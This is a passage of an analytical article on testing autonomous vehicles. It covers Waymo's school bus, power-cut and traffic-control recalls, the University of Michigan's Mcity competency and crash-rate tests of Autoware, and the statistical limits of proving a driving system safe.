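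Waymo also maintains that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they do perhaps ten times worse. School transport officials estimate from surveys that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. But neither Waymo nor Koopman has published violations per encounter, which would settle the disagreement. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for every relevant test and simulation, and for the criteria the software or a remote agent uses to decide that a car may proceed.

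Almost a year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced that investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the repair was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the public filing does not give the total. If the total includes Austin's first 19, there must have been at least 20 more after the repair. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March. The NTSB's investigation, which began in January 2026, is still open, and Koopman expected it to take one to two years. The Senate has also looked into the companies' use of remote agents, according to School Bus Fleet.

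### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance was also the weak point on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm their choice first, a precaution from the early days of the service. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up, and cars blocked traffic while they waited for an answer.

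This can happen quickly. Suppose 50 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 100 a minute. On a normal day they get 40 a minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new request has to wait 10 minutes at the junction.

To reveal this, the tester has to simulate the fleet, the streets and the remote staff together, and find the number of dark signals at which the queue starts to grow. A test of one car at one dark junction would not show it, however many variants it had. The cars' positions matter too. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance deals with each car separately.

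Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since started giving them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but it also means fewer human checks. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some of San Francisco's junctions that day, so the new behaviour also needs testing at junctions where an officer's signals replace the four-way-stop rule.

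### Obeying people who direct traffic

A car must obey an officer's hand signals to stop or go even when they contradict the traffic light. In temporal logic, this duty has the same form as the school bus rules, since a car told to stop must stay out of the junction until the officer or a colleague lets it go. Recognising when the duty ends is harder, though, because a school bus keeps its signals on for the whole stop, whereas an officer may hold up her hand for two seconds and then turn away to deal with another lane. The car then has to keep following an instruction it can no longer detect.

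On 20 November 2026, Waymo announced a recall for a failure of this kind and a separate one for closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) reports that a car might stop for an officer's hand signals but not stay stopped. This recall covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than the 17 September release. It came a year after the school bus repair. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed both the hand-signal fault and the school bus fault.

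Tests with an officer directing traffic should vary how long she looks away, whether her signals conflict with the traffic light, and whether she is waving at the tested car or the one beside it. They should also vary who gives the signals. The car can't rely on a uniform to decide whom to obey, because the federal list of competencies includes responding to ordinary citizens who direct traffic after a crash. But if it obeyed anyone who raised a hand, people could easily stop it for a prank or a robbery. The law gives a program little help in telling these people apart, so the tester has to decide case by case what the car should do.

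Road closures cause similar trouble. Waymo had already recalled its cars in June 2026 because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA (2026), it began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury.

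In another case, police were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Most drivers understand from the patrol cars' behaviour that they should stay back, even without signs or cones. A tester who based scenarios only on signs and lane markings would probably never write this one.

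California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide on 18 November, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Waymo had corrected the hand-signal fault with a software update before the recall, but at the end of November it was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem.

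## A complete competency test and its results

Waymo's engineers reported in 2022 that their software had met its collision avoidance criterion, but they did not report how many collisions it had. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a competency test with collision counts for every competency and an analysis of each failure. The software they tested passed 6 of 14 competencies. In a second test, in simulated everyday traffic, it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as human drivers do.

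### The Mcity ABC test

The Michigan test developed from the Mcity ABC Test, named after the university's closed test track. Peng (2019), in *Mcity ABC Test*, proposed it as an exam for automated vehicles before they drive on public roads. Peng (2020), in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, explained that the letters stand for accelerated evaluation, which concentrates on the most common risky situations; behaviour competence, which covers a wide range of scenarios from a library of 50; and corner cases, which push the vehicle towards the limits of its ODD.

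Every company would get the same number of easy, moderate and hard cases, without learning the exact speeds and distances in advance. Safety would be pass or fail, but a vehicle could also earn up to five stars for "roadmanship", roughly driving as other people expect. To show how this might work for left turns, Peng used recordings of 2,000 turns at one junction. Drivers never took a gap shorter than 3 seconds and always took one longer than 7.5 seconds. A car that refused a 10-second gap would be safe but get few stars.

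Mcity first demonstrated the test in June 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity’s test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021). By November 2023 it had become a two-part exam, with a "driver's license test" of basic skills, which the 2026 study calls the Behavioral Competency Test, and a "driving intelligence test" of dangerous situations. A shuttle from the company May Mobility began taking the exam that month, according to the university's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). An opinion article about the programme in The Hill says that several commercial systems also took the licence test and showed faults that their developers had to correct.

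### The software and the cases

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, open-source Level 4 software that many researchers use. They note that it may not drive as well as a commercial robotaxi system such as Waymo's. Its developers are preparing a successor, Autoware 2.0, and the company TIER IV has published a plan for it with the Autoware Foundation, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

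The competency test took place in simulation, and its operational design domain (ODD) was city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather. The simulator gave the software the exact position and speed of every road user, so the test did not cover perception. The failures are more serious as a result, because the software hit pedestrians whose exact position it knew. Some of the passes are also less impressive, since in 98 of 108 cut-in runs the software began to brake as soon as the other car started to move sideways, which would be very hard to do from camera images.

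The 14 competencies come from Peng's library and cover every type of collision between vehicles in the local crash records, as well as collisions with pedestrians. These crash types made up 63.3% of all crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. That figure counts crashes by type alone, so it includes crashes at night and in snow, which the test does not cover.

As with the cut-ins, the team mostly chose the 783 cases by how hard the car would have to brake, speed up or steer to avoid a collision. The team ran each case three times because the software may respond differently to the same situation. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, three runs have only a 27% chance of revealing it. The car fails the whole competency if it collides in any run.

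| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car that cuts in | 36 | 0 of 108 | Pass |
| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 0 of 120 | Pass |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0 of 108 | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0 of 150 | Pass |
| Respond to a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0 of 252 | Pass |
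| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0 of 119 | Pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 7 of 273 (3%) | Fail |
| Respond to a car turning right into the road ahead | 72 | 6 of 216 (3%) | Fail |
| Merge into a roundabout | 40 | 8 of 120 (7%) | Fail |
| Turn right | 37 | 36 of 111 (32%) | Fail |
| Respond to a car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 102 of 222 (46%) | Fail |
| Respond to a car turning left across the road ahead | 99 | 165 of 297 (56%) | Fail |
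| Respond to an oncoming car crossing into the lane | 51 | 109 of 153 (71%) | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78 of 99 (79%) | Fail |

The strict rule is defensible because the team tried to leave out cases where a collision was unavoidable. But it gives the left turn, with 7 collisions in 273 runs, the same result as the pedestrian test, with 78 in 99.

The result of six passes is also less stable than it looks, because Liu and colleagues reported six passes for a different set of competencies in an earlier version of the study, from May 2025. In that version, the software failed the cut-in test, with collisions in 14 of 46 cases, and the test with a car drifting over from the next lane. It passed the left turn and the roundabout merge, both of which it now fails. The left-turn test has since grown from 53 cases to 91, which may explain the new failure.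 The roundabout merge had 40 cases both times, so something else must explain that change.

### Where the software crashed

A driver who meets an oncoming car in her lane should usually steer away from it. Autoware never did so in the 153 runs, and it moved sideways by at most 3.4 centimetres in any of them.

The 44 runs without a collision are not good evidence of skill either. Twenty-four of them ended while the cars were still about 10 to 25 metres apart and the oncoming car was still in its own lane. In the other 20, Autoware slowed down and the cars passed each other with their centres 1.81 to 2.16 metres apart. Both cars are supposed to be 2 metres wide, so some of these runs should probably have counted as collisions.

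Away from crosswalks, the car hit the pedestrian in most runs, even though it was travelling at only 5 m/s (11 mph). The software began to brake 1.0 to 3.1 seconds after she stepped out, and often braked too gently. In the runs that ended in a collision, she was 6.6 to 23.7 metres ahead. At 5 m/s, a car braking at a mild 2.5 m/s² stops in 5 metres, so prompt braking would have prevented these collisions.

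The software gave way to the pedestrian in only 2 of the 33 cases, both with a starting distance of about 25 metres. In another five cases it avoided her by passing first. On crosswalks it began to brake within 1.5 seconds and never hit anyone, so tests on crosswalks alone would have missed the fault. In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues concluded that the software fails to recognise a pedestrian's intention to cross when she is not at a crosswalk.

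Cars turning left across the road caused two kinds of collision. In 102 of these collisions, Autoware kept going at 5 m/s after the other car began to turn. It started braking about 2.3 seconds later in most of them and never braked in 23. In the other 63 collisions, the other car set off when Autoware was within 1.3 metres of the area where their paths crossed, or already inside it. Autoware was braking at that point, which kept it in danger for longer, and speeding up would probably have been better.

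The test with a right-turning car shows why it helps to repeat each case. Autoware did not brake in any of its six collisions. In one case, it did not brake in the first run but braked and avoided the collision in the next two. The starting conditions were almost identical, with a time to collision of 1.25 seconds in the first run and 1.26 to 1.28 seconds in the others.

In other failures, Autoware started braking in time but braked too weakly. When it hit a car while merging into a roundabout, it had begun to brake within 0.6 seconds, but at an average of less than 3 m/s² when it needed 3.4 to 4.1. A dry road allows braking at about 7 m/s². When another car merged into the roundabout, Autoware braked at 0.5 m/s² or less in 96 of the 102 collisions. In two of the collisions, it got ahead of the merging car and then slowed almost to a stop, and the other car hit it from behind.

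Average braking can also hide a fault. In the 36 collisions during right turns, the average was about what the situation required, but the car braked too gently at first and did most of its slowing in the last second.

### What the behaviour scores add

Liu and colleagues also score every run without a collision on a five-step scale from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative". They use measures such as the smallest distance between the road users and the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving the area where their paths cross and the other entering it. These measurements show that several of the six passes involved odd driving:

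| Competency passed | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Cut-in | Braked at about 2 m/s² on average, whether it needed 0.1 or 4.9 |
| Car following | Stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind the car ahead, and typically 8.5 |
| Car drifting over from the next lane | Drew level with the rear of the other car in 31 of 108 runs |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | In 140 of 150 runs, waited at least 2 seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path, or was still waiting when the run ended |
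| Stopped vehicle | Stopped 4 to 8 metres away in 168 runs and drove past in the other 84, with as little as 24 centimetres to spare |
| Traffic light | Always made the right decision to stop or go, but stopped beyond the line every time, by 0.4 to 1.6 metres |

At 30 km/h, a gap of 8.5 seconds is 71 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into such a gap, and the software would keep braking for them. The test could not show whether this braking causes crashes, because none of the cases includes a car behind the one being tested.

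The pass rule did not cover where the car stopped at traffic lights, although a human examiner might well mark down a learner who crossed the stop line at every red light. The traffic-light competency was also the only one that tested a traffic law directly. Liu and colleagues say testers should add scenarios for other local laws.

The labels are rough, which makes them less useful than the measurements. A post-encroachment time of 1.5 to 2 seconds counts as normal, so a car that gives a pedestrian 2.1 seconds is "conservative". Some boundaries come from studies of human driving, but the team chose others to suit its own vehicles and cases. Stopping 6 metres behind a badly parked van counts as ultra-conservative, although a driver may need that much room to pull out around it.

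The cut-in test also seems to have been easier than it should have been. The medium- and high-risk cut-ins were designed to require braking of at least 1.96 m/s², and they made up at least 70 of the 108 runs. But according to the team's measurements, only two runs required more than 2 m/s². This could help explain how software that always braked at about 2 m/s² passed.

### How the Driving Intelligence Test works

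In the Driving Intelligence Test, the software drives laps of a simulated Mcity among other traffic. The route includes junctions with traffic lights, roundabouts and a 1,000-foot main street. A lap ends when the car crashes or completes the circuit. Unlike the cars in the competency test, the other vehicles respond to the tested car, and their behaviour changes from lap to lap.

Standard traffic models produce drivers who never crash, so the team added human error. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These lapses lead to dangerous cut-ins, cars running red lights and drivers failing to give way. Liu and colleagues explain in the first part of the study that they adjusted the probability of each kind of error until the simulated crashes matched real crash statistics. Each round of adjustment could at most double or halve a probability.

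The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. This check is necessary, but according to the 2025 version, the team had used the same records to set the error probabilities. The close agreement therefore shows mainly that the adjustment worked. Crash data from another city would be a better check. The team also had no real data to compare with the simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times at lights.

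At the human rate, a car would crash once every 333,000 miles, so ordinary simulated traffic would reveal very little about a good system. The team therefore makes dangerous moves by other drivers much more frequent. The 2025 version multiplies the probability of these moves by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere.

Importance sampling corrects for this by making each crash count for less if the simulation made the events leading to it more likely. The estimated crash rate is

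P(A) ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) P(A | xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

Here n is the number of laps, and xᵢ is everything the other drivers did on lap i. P(A | xᵢ) is 1 if lap i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. P(x) is the probability of the other drivers' actions in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is their probability in the altered simulation. The weight W is P(x)/q(x).

Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of the tested car on 1 lap in 10,000, and the tested car crashes half the time when this happens. The true rate is then 1 crash in 20,000 laps. A test of 1,000 ordinary laps has a 90% chance of including no such driver. If the simulation raises the probability to 1 in 10, the 1,000 laps will include about 100 of these drivers and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, which matches the true rate.

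The method works less well for crashes that the simulation does not make more likely. If the car also crashes through its own fault on one of the 900 laps without a red-light runner, that lap has a weight of 0.9999/0.9 = 1.11, so this single crash raises the estimate 23-fold, to about 1 in 860. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends heavily on whether a rare crash occurred during the test. A reliable estimate would require many more laps.

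The simulation identifies dangerous moves by estimating how likely a human-like driver would be to crash. A move that is harmless to a human driver but causes the software to make mistakes may therefore stay rare in the simulation.

### The crash rate for Autoware

From about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 332 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate.

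The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the software. The simulator counts impacts below 5 mph, while Peng notes that human drivers under-report minor crashes. If the Michigan figure is an average for all the state's roads, it includes long stretches of motorway, whereas a lap of Mcity has many junctions and roundabouts. But even if the true human crash rate on such a route were ten times as high, Autoware would still crash 100 times as often as human drivers would.

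Other choices favour the software. It had perfect information about the vehicles around it and never drove at night or in rain. The team left out laps in which the car got stuck. The crashes that the study describes all involve other vehicles, so the software's failure to give way to pedestrians away from crosswalks may not have affected the figure. The figure also comes from one small site. Every lap had different traffic on the same road layout, and a different set of junctions could give a very different rate.

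The crash rate is exactly the same in the 2025 and 2026 versions, although the competency results changed. The team may therefore have used older software or different settings to measure the crash rate than it used for the latest competency results.

### Faults that appeared only in traffic

The laps revealed a fault that the competency test had missed. On a small roundabout, another car edged into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware tried to plan a new route around the car, hit a software error and stayed where it was. The error occurred only when the two cars were in one particular relative position. The competency test has 114 roundabout cases, but the analysis of its failures does not mention this error. The team reported it to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

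In another case, Autoware had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the junction and blocked traffic. It had predicted that a car on the cross street would drive straight through a red light, so it waited for that car. Its prediction software ignored traffic lights, a limitation already documented in Autoware's manual. Autoware had made the right choice at every light in the competency test, but that test only required it to decide whether to stop or go when its own light turned yellow. The fault appeared only when the software had to account for a light and another car together.

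Liu and colleagues also report that Autoware tends not to yield when it has the right of way. In a roundabout, it would not slow down for an aggressive driver until the other car was already in its path. The competency test had revealed much the same weakness, with collisions in 46% of runs, so the laps mainly confirmed that the problem also occurs in normal traffic.

The crash rate doesn't include the stuck car or the needless stop on green, because neither was a crash. An engineer has to watch the laps to find such faults.

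### The track tests

The team also put Autoware in a real Lincoln MKZ and drove it around the Mcity track. As in Waabi's mixed reality tests, a computer simulated the surrounding traffic, but here it sent the traffic's positions directly to the software, so the test again left out perception. The Lincoln had several virtual crashes. In one, a simulated car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. Liu and colleagues think it could have avoided the collision by acting earlier. These laps support the simulator's model of the car but not its model of human drivers, because the other drivers on the track were simulated too.

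The team ran part of the competency test on a Tesla Model 3 using version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which a human driver has to supervise. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms, which adjusted their movements to the Tesla's so that each encounter began at the planned distance and speed. The team attached only a GPS receiver to the Tesla, which had to detect the dummies with its own cameras.

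The Tesla faced five cases of a car turning left across its path and five of a child crossing away from a crosswalk. It passed all ten at a normal speed of 20 mph. Autoware had failed both competencies badly in simulation, although it didn't need to detect anything there.

The Tesla test showed that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help, which was its purpose. The result is weak evidence of competency, because five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Autoware failed the left turn because it collided in 5 of its 91 cases. If it had been tested on only five of those cases, picked at random, it would have had a 75% chance of passing.

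## Whether passing the tests shows that a system is safe

Passing every test on a list of competencies shows that a system is safe only if the test runs were numerous and representative enough to rule out a dangerous failure rate. The list must also include every skill that matters, and the system must still perform those skills when it needs several at once. Finally, the company must deploy the same software it tested, without having tuned it to the tests.

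### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails a fraction p of all cut-ins, and a tester draws n cut-ins at random. The chance that the system passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the system passes all of 300 cut-ins, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of cut-ins.

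Autoware, the open-source software in the Michigan test, passed all 36 of its cut-in cases. If those cases were a random sample of cut-ins, its true failure rate could still be 8%. Running each case three times adds little evidence, because the repeats use the same distances and speeds.

But Liu and colleagues deliberately took more of the 36 cases from the dangerous end of the range, so the sample wasn't random and even the 8% bound doesn't apply. The way cases are chosen affects which faults a test can find. Suppose a test covers speeds from 30 to 70 km/h, and a system misjudges oncoming cars only when they travel at 44 to 46 km/h, which is 5% of that range. A tester who always uses 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 km/h will never find the fault, however many runs they do. Thirty-six speeds drawn at random would have an 84% chance of including at least one that reveals it.

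Chosen cases can also make a system look worse than it is. If the system fails only the hardest 1% of cut-ins, and a third of the test cases come from that 1%, it will fail a third of the test. To estimate a failure rate in traffic from chosen cases, the tester needs either a weight for each case or an assumption about the cases in between, such as the Michigan team's assumption that a system passing one case will pass similar ones.

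A failure rate per case is still not a crash rate. The tester also has to know how often the situation arises:

crashes per mile = Σ (encounters of type i per mile) × (chance of a crash in each)

Human drivers have about 3 crashes per million miles, according to Michigan's records. The table shows how low the failure rate in a single type of encounter must be to keep crashes within that rate, and how many random cases a system would have to pass without a failure to demonstrate it. The frequencies are illustrative.

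| The encounter occurs once every | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean random cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 1 in 33,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 330 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 miles | 3 in 10 | 9 |

Ordinary encounters need by far the most testing, though most people would plan a test the other way round. If cut-ins occur every 10 miles, a failure rate of 8% would mean 8,000 crashes per million miles. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because a system meets many different rare situations, and the crashes from all of them count towards the same total. A rare encounter may also be much more likely to kill someone, in which case the tester has to work from the rate of deaths.

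### Counting miles instead of cases

A tester can avoid the conversion by treating each mile of real traffic as one case. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses this approach to calculate how far a fleet must drive without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that it is at least as good as a benchmark based on American human drivers. The last two rows below apply the formula to the paper's other benchmarks.

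| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

For the Michigan rate of 3 crashes per million miles, the answer is about a million miles.

These are minimum distances. A single death during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data from 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe by test driving them before sale, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever methods they used.

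*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies reached their estimates of billions of miles with models that assume a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the same formula as the 3/n rule.

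Their fleet of 100 cars now looks small. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but it considers this too few to compare deaths separately. The national benchmark also includes motorways, which the company's comparison leaves out.

Simulated miles are much cheaper, but they measure safety in the simulator's traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the Michigan team's simulator, put Autoware's crash rate at 4.16 per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The team's full assessment put it at 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. More of the drop in that ratio comes from the human benchmark, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, than from Autoware's lower crash rate.

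### Situations that no test includes

No number of runs will reveal a failure in a situation that the tests leave out. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, made this point in 肖逸思's *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (October 2026), an interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Asked about an American claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, he replied that, on technical grounds, the figure does not prove safety. Simulated miles are meaningful only if the company relates them to real miles and states the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration.

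His deeper objection is that self-driving has no coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests have included every possible dangerous situation. Without one, he says, nobody has a scientific basis for claiming that a robotaxi is safe.

Ordinary software does have such criteria. If a program charges one parking fee for stays under an hour and another for longer stays, two tests, one for each fee, will run every branch of the code, and a tool can confirm that they do. A neural network has no comparable list of branches, because it performs much the same arithmetic for an empty road as for a child in fog. Testers instead have to list situations in the outside world, and no ready-made list of those exists.

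Researchers have proposed several substitutes. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists scenario coverage, situation coverage and requirement coverage. A situation-coverage score records which arrangements of road users and surroundings the tests have produced, and how many times. But *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a review of the field, found that researchers did not use the same terms. In August 2026, Shinde and colleagues wrote that how much coverage is enough was still an open question. They cite earlier work showing a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that computers can run.

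A coverage score of 100% means only that the tests exercised everything in the tester's description of the road. If the description records how hard it is raining but not the depth of water on the ground, the tests can reach full coverage without including a flood.

Waymo's collision avoidance tests leave out some dangers by design. They cover only conflicts that somebody else starts. They don't include sensor failures or faults that might show up in easy situations, which Kusano and colleagues assign to other parts of Waymo's safety work. If the car swerves around a cyclist into the next lane, the tests also don't count the risk that a third driver then hits it. An outsider therefore can't judge any of these dangers from a pass.

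Sifakis is right about simulated miles, but his conclusion is too strong if it extends to miles on the road. A road record needs no coverage criterion. If a fleet drives ten million miles and has five crashes, the estimate of its crash rate includes the effect of every situation it met, even those nobody had thought of. Medical researchers rely on the same reasoning when they test a drug without listing every way patients differ. Simulated miles lack this advantage because a situation missing from the simulator can't occur. The estimate from road miles applies only to similar roads and the same software, and it is weak for very rare events. These limits are serious, but the estimate still has a scientific basis.

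Testers can also estimate how much they have missed. Waymo's scenario set had no counterpart for 25% of the simulated collisions, give or take about four percentage points. Kusano and colleagues argue that repeating the check and adding the missing cases each time makes the set converge on a representative one. If the missing share fell from batch to batch, that would be good evidence for their claim.

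A formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during their wartime codebreaking can be used to estimate how much a collection of recorded conflicts has missed. The chance that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 recorded conflicts include 30 types that occurred only once, about 3% of future conflicts will be of a type that isn't in the collection. The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides the types, and the missing 3% might include the deadliest ones. A regulator could still ask for this estimate, which a total of simulated miles doesn't provide.

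Sifakis has ties to the industry. Since June he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from about a hundred cars to 100,000 by 2030. His objection applies equally to Caocao's tests.

### Skills that work only separately

The combined list from PATH and Waymo has 47 skills, which make 1,081 pairs and 16,215 groups of three. Most of these combinations never occur or add no difficulty, but a few create a task that none of the skills involves on its own.

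Passing separate tests of two skills does not show that a car can handle situations that combine them. For example, a car might pass one test of following the vehicle ahead and another of stopping when the barriers come down at a railway crossing. It could then follow a lorry onto the tracks while the barriers are up and, when the lorry stops for a queue, stop two metres behind it on the rails. Both skills would have worked as they did in the tests. The duty to wait until there is room on the far side arises only when there is a queue at a crossing, so a tester who checks the two skills separately may never test for it.

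Sifakis counts about 15 driving manoeuvres. He says engineers can verify each one alone but must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres make 105 pairs, few enough to examine one by one.

Engineers can join proofs about two consecutive manoeuvres by comparing where the first manoeuvre ends with where the second begins. Suppose they have proved that a lane change always ends at least 1 second behind the new car ahead, and that the system can follow safely from any gap of 1.6 seconds or more. Neither proof covers what happens after a lane change that ends with a gap of 1.2 seconds. The engineers can require a larger gap before the lane change or extend the second proof to cover gaps down to 1 second. Once the second proof covers every gap the lane change can end with, they don't have to test the whole sequence from the start.

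Combining proofs is harder when the system has to do two things at once, as at the railway crossing, because engineers have to show that at least one available action satisfies both demands. The method also assumes that they can state the conditions under which each manoeuvre starts and ends, which is difficult with an end-to-end network because it has no separate part for a manoeuvre such as changing lanes.

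Caocao is applying a similar approach to picking up and dropping off passengers. It divides the job into choosing where to stop, planning the route in and out, making the stop, and coordinating the systems, and it checks the results in simulation and in real cars. Sifakis considers this the right way to start. Each part can then be tested separately, but Caocao will still have to test the whole stop, for instance with a cyclist passing on the kerb side as a door opens.

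Autoware's needless stop at a green light, which the Michigan competency test had not revealed, was a small failure of this kind. Testers could look for such faults more systematically by comparing failure rates. If a system fails 1% of left turns in rain and 1% of left turns behind a parked truck, and the faults are unrelated, it should fail about 2% of left turns with both. If it fails 10%, that would show that the combination causes failures beyond those each condition causes alone, and the tester should then add a third condition.

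Kusano and colleagues combined some conditions, such as a parked vehicle that hides a car pulling out of a driveway. But they chose to test a broad range of scenarios rather than every combination of conditions, partly because Waymo wanted an answer within several weeks of selecting a software version. They rely on other simulations to find unexpected combinations.

### Known tests and changing software

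Developers repair the failures that a test reveals, so if the test stays the same, its pass rate will rise faster than the system improves. Suppose a system fails 50 of 1,000 published variants. The variants were a fair random sample, so the system's failure rate is about 5%. The engineers work on those 50 until all 1,000 pass. Their repairs also fix half of the similar cases that aren't in the test, so the true failure rate drops to about 2.5%. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 passes without a failure would put the rate below 0.3%, but the true rate is more than eight times that. The rule no longer applies because the engineers used the test results to change the system.

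Secret cases prevent this only if the tester also limits the number of attempts. A system that fails 5% of cases has a 16% chance of passing all of 36 random cases. If the company may try again with 36 new cases after each failure, it has an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts without improving the software. The tester should therefore publish the number of attempts with the result.

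Engineers also need to test a repair on new cases, because testing it only on the recordings that exposed the fault shows just that it works on those recordings. In early 2026, Koopman counted two failed attempts by Waymo to fix its school bus problem and asked how anyone could trust the next announcement of a fix.

He also concluded that if the school bus failures were new in autumn 2025, Waymo had driven its earlier miles with different software, and those miles did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions when it compares itself with human drivers. It replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for reliable statistics, and that researchers have long pooled different makers' versions of features such as automatic braking.

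Pooling is a reasonable way to find out how the fleet has affected road safety so far, but it is a poor basis for approving next month's release. Quartz put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles at the end of March, and the total rose by roughly 50 million by the end of June. At that pace, one version would have to stay unchanged for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles. No company will freeze its software for that long, and doing so would be dangerous if it left known faults unrepaired.

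Simulation has an advantage over road testing when a company updates its software. The new version has no road record yet, but the company can rerun its whole set of scenarios and look for any that the old version passed and the new one fails. This comparison works even if the scenarios are a poor sample of traffic, because both versions run the same ones. It can't reveal a new fault in a situation outside the set, so the company also needs new scenarios for each release.

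### The record on the road

Waymo is the only company whose driverless crash rate outsiders can readily compare with that of human drivers, because it publishes its mileage. The data on its crashes come from reports that NHTSA requires from every company operating automated vehicles.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, which Waymo's own researchers published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

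An outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024, involving several companies, and kept the 736 that were crashes on public roads with the system driving. Because automated fleets report scratches that a human driver would never mention to the police, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

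| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
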